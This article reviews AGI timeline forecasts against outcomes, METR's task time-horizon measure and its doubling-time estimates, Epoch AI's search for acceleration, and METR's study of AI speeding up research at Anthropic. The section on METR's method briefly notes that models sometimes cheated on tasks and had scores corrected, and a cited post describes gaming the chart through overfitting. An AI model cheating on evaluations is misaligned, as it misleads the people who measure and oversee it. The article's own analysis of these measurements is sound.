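| LeCun | Reported June 2026 | Rejects the concept of AGI | None |
| Marcus | June 2026 | AGI on Hassabis's January definition | After 2029 |

Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and he said the same at Davos in January. By May he was suggesting about 2030. Soon afterwards, at Stanford, he said 2030, plus or minus a year, and in October he said two to three years. His strict January definition required a system that could come up with a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and control a body as an athlete does. If he still holds to that definition, he now expects robots with an athlete's skill by 2029, which is hard to believe given the present state of robot hands. He may have relaxed the definition without saying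 so. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take AI seriously.

The term AGI also covers even more modest claims. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI already exists, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made the uncheckable claim that AI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI.

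### Short-range forecasts and their results

Two reviews compare predictions with what happened. One, by Epoch AI, covers 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The other is by Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts along with those of the other members.

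| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | AI Digest survey | 40% at end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% at end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd | 23% at end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | AI Digest survey | 62% at end of 2025 | 82% |
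| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | AI Digest survey | 88% at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Length of software task done with 80% success | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours at end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest survey | $16 billion at end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
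| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% at end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on jobs and economic output | Most forecasters | Nothing large by now | Nothing large |

LEAP's forecast of task length was out of date before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The panel's experts and superforecasters had expected roughly that for the end of the year, and the public had expected slightly less. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked right in October.

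Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also projected scores by adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. If a score has just risen from 5% to 10%, a forecaster who adds five points each time expects 20% after two more steps, while one who doubles it expects 40%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but on these tests it continued for longer than he expected.

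These misses are not independent. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that progress will return to its old pace will forecast too low on mathematics, programming and task length, so the table contains fewer separate mistakes than it seems to.

The AI Digest group predicted test scores much more accurately, although its forecasts were too low on cybersecurity and a little too high on software repair. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Members who knew about it had an advantage because they had much less further progress to predict.

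They were less accurate about danger. OpenAI then rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act without human control, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A common way to mark such answers is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

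B = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n.

A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The group scored (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than if it had answered 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that the group forecasts badly, but most of its error came from one of them. On that question, many respondents argued that AI would not invent truly new weapons. But the rating could also rise if AI gave useful help to people with little training, which they wrongly thought was unlikely too.

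### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers told AI Impacts that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

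LEAP's experts did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6% a year, so they allowed for an early success, but few can have expected one in 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a wide gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known solutions and its ability to find something new. The gap turned out to be small, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

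A few people expected fast progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. The year ended without a solution, but McLau missed by nine months, while the median researcher missed by decades. A yes-or-no scorecard would count his forecast as a failure and would not yet have scored the researchers' forecasts.

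How relevant this is to AGI depends on whether other work is like mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Nobody can check a business strategy or a diplomatic agreement that way. Hassabis argued in January that solving a conjecture is much easier than thinking of an important new one, and that current systems were nowhere near being able to think of one. The results of 2026 do not refute him, but they weaken the common argument that AI must be far from human level because it cannot do original work, since for many people a Millennium Prize problem was the standard example of original work.

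### The 90% of code and other promises

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* agreed that he was probably wrong, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was quite high. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. The forecast was clearly wrong for code worldwide in 2025, because most companies had barely begun to change how they worked, but it was much closer at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reports that in January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Amodei said the company's engineers no longer wrote code and instead edited what its Claude models produced.

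At the same event he said that a model might do everything software engineers do, from start to finish, in six to twelve months, which means by January 2027 at the latest. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of research tasks lasting four to eight hours, so this forecast will probably miss its date too.

Elon Musk's record is worse. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the same prediction with a later date, and says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. Musk first put the event 20 months away, and 28 months later he still put it 16 months away. His forecasts for robotaxis and robots, which depended on factories and moving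 parts, have slipped further.

AI Forecast Ledger has judged five of the eleven forecasts it follows and found one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Amodei's claim about code, Musk's about intelligence and Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong, and it uses "missed" both for forecasts that come true a few months late and for those nowhere near coming true.

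Todd looked at how late the company heads were and judged them less harshly. They were nearly the only group that was too optimistic over the past eighteen months, but only slightly. Someone who read "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. If the same factor of one to three held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would mean between late 2028 and late 2035, and Anthropic's early 2027 could stretch to about 2031. Nobody knows whether it does. Todd's rule comes from a period of unusually fast progress, and a company head knows far more about a model due in six months than about one due in three years.

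Company heads also have a financial interest in predicting AGI soon, since investors pay more for a company that is close to it. That doesn't make their forecasts wrong, and they see new models before anyone else. Assuming their forecasts would come true late would have predicted 2026 better than ignoring them.

Shane Legg has predicted roughly human-level AI for the late 2020s since 1999 and has hardly moved his date. In 2011 he gave a full probability distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which puts its median at about 2027. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that he stands by a 50% chance by 2028, and he said in September that he was still comfortable with it. Musk tends to choose a new date when his target comes near, whereas Legg's has gone from 17 years away in 2011 to about two now. When Legg started, most people thought AGI was 50 to 100 years off, so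 he has already been right that the field would adopt dates like his.

Legg's milestone, however, has become easier to reach. He used to speak of roughly human-level AGI, but The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now separates minimal AGI from "full" AGI, which would cover feats such as new scientific theories and would come three to six years later. If his 2028 date is for minimal AGI, his date for full AGI is 2031 to 2034. He also said in 2024 that widespread practical use was decades away, because AI would first have to become cheaper and robots better.

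### Jobs and output

Economists who expected AI to have little effect on employment or output by now were right. Todd was also right when he wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Some AI Digest respondents expected a shock to the job market to alarm the public. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

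Epoch AI's review quotes a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that fits these results: AI becomes more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. The main evidence against him is that the three companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly five times what it had been a year earlier, and twice what even a group of AI enthusiasts had expected. But revenue forecasts can also be too high, and Todd thinks his median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too optimistic.

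AI revenue can grow very quickly for years before it shows in national statistics. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of 1% of American output. If it tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach 1% in mid-2027 and 3% in mid-2028. People who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it should therefore both have expected little visible effect on the economy in 2026, and the lack of one does not yet show who is right. It does count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now.

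### From test scores to AGI dates

Skill at predicting test scores may not extend to predicting AGI. Epoch AI divided the AI Digest respondents into those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. The group expecting them by 2030 predicted higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group expecting them later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

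Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecast was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away, differ largely over what the benchmarks measure. RE-Bench, for example, sets AI seven problems in machine learning research. The AI Digest group predicted a score of 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. But the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks going on at once. Erdil thinks the gap between the two may take decades to close, and even perfect forecasts of RE-Bench scores would not be evidence for or against his view.

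Forecasters who chose a late date because they thought AI was improving slowly should have moved it earlier after the progress of 2025 and 2026. Those who doubt that tests matter have less reason to change their forecasts because of scores, but solved open problems and revenue growth are harder for them to dismiss. LEAP's members changed their views only modestly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.2 points among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters.

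Most forecasters are also overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answers to various questions about AI. One question was how the best AI system would rank against the human entrants in a programming contest by 2027. Respondents could have guaranteed they were right by answering "between 0% and 100%", but they gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them. They were overconfident on every question, whether or not they expected AGI soon.

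By late 2026 many forecasters were again moving their dates earlier, after METR's November report on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can take over AI research in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that a little below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He also complains that they should have changed their dates months before, since the AI companies had already described how fast they were going. FutureSearch makes a similar point about its own chart, that a forecaster who expects to shorten a timeline next month has a reason to shorten it today. But it is hard to know which way the next change will go. During 2025 several people on that chart moved their dates later and only Todd moved his earlier, so a forecaster who extended that pattern at the end of the year would have moved in the wrong direction.

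## The trend in how long a task AI can finish

No test score can rise above 100%, so a test stops being useful once models do well on it. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, and people outside the field can understand its unit, hours of skilled human work. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in the Indian Express, describes METR's chart of time horizons as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, who look to it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

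### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which runs as follows.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take days.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
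3. An AI model with suitable software tools attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

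The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t))).

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points imply a β of about 0.41, and the formula then gives the model's chance of finishing a task of any other length.

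| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 completes it |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds, so the model has some chance of finishing a week's work but sometimes fails at work of a few minutes. The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

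A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original tests. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

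### Successive estimates of the doubling time

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date).

In January 2026, METR published a revision with 228 tasks instead of 170 and moved the tests to different software, which made little difference. The table combines horizons from the revision with older and newer ones. GPT-2's horizon comes from *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research.

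| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
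| Best public models, on new tasks | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | |

The January revision left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged but shortened it for recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of this apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and a higher one for a newer model make the trend line steeper, even though the models have not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

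Estimates for short periods are also based on only a few models. In August 2025, Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Both are much longer than the 89 days that METR later calculated for 2024 and 2025 together, using more models and different tasks.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours twenty months later suggests a slightly slower rate of 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different tasks.

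Going from GPT-2's two seconds to 27 hours takes 15.6 doublings, an average of one every six months. That total is close to the rough count made earlier for the chessboard.

### Extending the line

If the horizon is now 27 hours and its doubling time is D, the wait for a longer horizon L is

D × log₂(L / 27).

The table counts from November 2026 and compares METR's latest rate with its original one.

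| Length of task | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 167 hours | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year, 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Forty-year career, 80,000 hours | 11.5 | 42 months (spring 2030) | 81 months (summer 2033) |

These dates are for a 50% success rate on software tasks that a computer can score, not for AGI. To derive a date for AGI, a forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon AGI would need and how well the tests represent other work. Effects short of AGI are also hard to match to a horizon. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need a horizon of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies. By the autumn, when the best public models had a horizon of just over three working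 days, the AI Futures Project had already calculated a speed-up of 1.7 times at Anthropic.

### Too few long tasks

METR's data are thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took people 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model can score a much longer horizon by getting a few of these long tasks right through luck or overfitting (learning quirks of the test instead of a general skill).

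By May 2026 METR was warning that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. Replacing the tasks is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR did add much longer tasks for its November update, which let it measure above 16 hours again.

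METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people, so a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. It also treats each estimate as exact, even when only one or two people succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for both problems. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the true horizons could be higher or lower by a factor of 2.3.

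The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a 2.3-fold error would move the dates in the last table by about four months. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test. In that case, METR underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical professional, and horizons may have grown faster than the chart shows.

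### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year shows how hard the measure is to predict even a year ahead. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend would bring the record to somewhat less than 20 hours. She went a little higher because recent growth might have been faster than that trend.

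Five weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so by February the record had already risen by much of what was expected for the whole year. Cotra did not trust the exact figure, but she had other evidence. METR's set included 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Given very precise instructions, AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. These projects would take a person weeks or months. She therefore replaced the forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, with a guess of over 100 hours.

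METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to the first forecast. If the February estimate of 12 hours was correct and the two sets of tasks were equally hard, the horizon only slightly more than doubled in nine months, which is slower than the original seven-month trend. But the true February horizon could have been as low as 5.3 hours, in which case it doubled every 3.8 months, close to the rate METR now reports. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably too high, or the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length. Cotra knew the estimate was noisy but still changed her forecast a lot because of it.

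She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, with no people needed for either ideas or implementation. In January other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but by March she again thought it was about right. With less than four weeks of the year left, people are still central to research at OpenAI, so full automation will almost certainly not happen by the deadline. Her forecast already treated it as unlikely, so this outcome is little evidence of whether 10% was a reasonable estimate.

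### Clean tasks and judgement

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because most office work, unlike METR's tasks, can't be scored automatically. He also cites limitations that METR itself published. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them rarely have severe consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small group of people, drawn largely from its own circles.

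METR accepts much of this. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. In one comparison, project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests on SWE-bench, often because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels. That is a reason to expect progress elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about work that automatic tests cannot score.

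In May 2026, just after METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, some commentators said the model had broken the chart. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at 50% success, a low bar for any worker, and that plenty of room remained on the same tasks at 80% or 95%. He also attributed much of the recent gain to tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, which may help less outside programming.

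The 80% horizons are much shorter, and for a while they also seemed to be growing more slowly. Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. By May the 80% record had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, nearly seven times Opus 4.5's original figure, so reliability on METR's tasks is also improving quickly.

METR also tested judgement directly in its November update, with the poor results mentioned earlier. Newsroom America reports that the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests of AI, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models are probably weak at judgement because developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming, but a good choice of research direction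 is much harder to reward because it may take months to prove right. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can yet say whether judgement is a few months or many years behind programming.

METR has also tried a measure based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per attempt. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training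 about 1% and 1.5% faster. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's time. That is close to the time horizons of the best models in 2026, even though this task is more like real research. The estimate is very uncertain and comes from a single contest with an exact score.

### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

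The best evidence on how METR's figures relate to ordinary work comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published their agents' success rates on tasks their own staff needed done. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

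For comparison, Naam estimated the same models' scores on METR's tests from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates were roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times higher than the real figures. METR had expected a gap of only up to ten times, because the people it timed did not know the projects.

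If the gap stayed fixed at a factor of 41, or 5.4 doublings, then at METR's latest rate AI would reach any given horizon on real work only about 19 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

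OpenAI's own figures seem to support that claim at 80% success, but much less at 50%. The success rates given earlier for March and October cover tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. If we assume typical lengths of three and six hours, METR's formula gives these rough horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

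The figures in the 80% row come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data, but the October figure is close to Naam's. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months.

One possible explanation is that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. If so, more capable models would do little to raise the 80% horizon until people wrote better instructions or the models learned to ask questions. Naam tried to correct for such failures, but the right correction is uncertain. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is about 11 times OpenAI's figure, close to the gap METR had expected.

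The jobs that an office could hand to an AI without checking the work are many times shorter than the task lengths on METR's chart. Even so, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, which does not fit the claim that AI is hardly improving at real work. For automating research, the 50% figure may matter more where failures are easy to detect, and the 80% figure where somebody has to check every result by hand.

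### Why the trend might bend upwards

Some forecasters expect growth in time horizons to become superexponential, partly because long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, since each step depends on the one before. A month of programming is easier to divide, and companies nearly always split multi-year projects into smaller pieces for a team. Cotra suggests that most such projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI that could dependably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Its horizon, as METR measures it, would then rise sharply without a comparable jump in skill.

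A 2,000-hour project would contain 25 such pieces. If the AI had a 50% chance of getting each one right and nobody could tell which had failed, the chance of getting all 25 right would be about one in 34 million. If tests could catch every failure, the AI would need about two attempts per piece on average. The argument is therefore much stronger for software than for work that is hard to check. Cotra also doubts that dividing projects this way will work completely, because the pieces have to fit together. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months.

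A colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it, instead of one person. The two times are nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could soon diverge. On that view, the AI time horizon measured by one person's working time should have begun to grow faster than exponentially in 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours shows no obvious jump of this kind, although its tasks may still be too short to reveal one.

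The other main reason is that AI may speed up its own development. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. The loop could slow if researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

Growth could also slow for reasons unrelated to this loop. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been able to increase reinforcement learning quickly because it used little of their computing power at first, but they could not keep doing so once it used a large share. METR's November rate does not show that slowdown, but it could still appear in 2027.

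A slowdown would change when the horizon reaches one work year much more than a moderate acceleration would. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there in 22 months. The wait would fall to 17 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and rise to 43 months if doublings went back to taking seven months.

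## Whether AI progress is speeding up, and how far AI is the cause

AI progress is accelerating only if its doubling times are getting shorter, so it can be very fast without accelerating. The forecasts with the earliest dates for AGI depend on acceleration. In most of them, AI causes it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers build a better model that then helps them more with the next one. Progress has sped up at least once since 2023 on the kinds of test that AI companies work hardest on. At Anthropic, AI is probably now causing much of the speedup. It is much less clear whether AI can keep accelerating its own development.

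### Epoch AI's search for acceleration

To compare the pace of progress in 2023 with the pace in 2026, researchers need a measure that works for the models of both years. Most benchmarks don't, because old models score close to zero on the new ones and new models score close to 100% on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. In the simplest version of this method, the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

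1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))),

where a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. Two models can then have comparable scores without having taken the same tests, provided that other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

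Each point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. A straight line on the index therefore means steady progress, as it does on METR's logarithmic chart, and acceleration makes the line steeper.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one allowed a break in the line, and one used separate lines for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and all other models. The other five bent upwards, and the steepest reached infinity on a definite date.

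A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on results it had held back. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on scores from the next six months. It then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch AI chose the curve with the smallest average error and checked whether dropping individual results changed the choice.

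On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the separate lines for reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but cannot show whether it sped up once or is still speeding up. In a shorter analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 on the ECI, where growth became 90% faster, and to October 2024 on the time horizon, where it became 40% faster.

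Results on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace could easily go undetected. Epoch AI also suggests that developers have not recently trained models for such restricted conditions.

The second explanation would limit what the other three measures can show. Those measures consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have aimed at both directly, and reinforcement learning works best on them because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. WeirdML's answers are easy to check too, so its result suggests that the gains may also depend on how closely a test resembles the training.

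AI cannot have caused much of the 2024 acceleration, because that year's coding agents were too weak to help researchers much. The case for recursive self-improvement rests on developments since late 2025, and the most detailed evidence comes from one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training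 between July and October.

METR's published case centres on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI contains more programming and agent tasks than the ECI, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. The estimated speed-up varies with the data and the method.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
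|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, earlier estimate without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| AECI, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, at 1.9 times the old pace. METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case the speed-up is smaller than it looks, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

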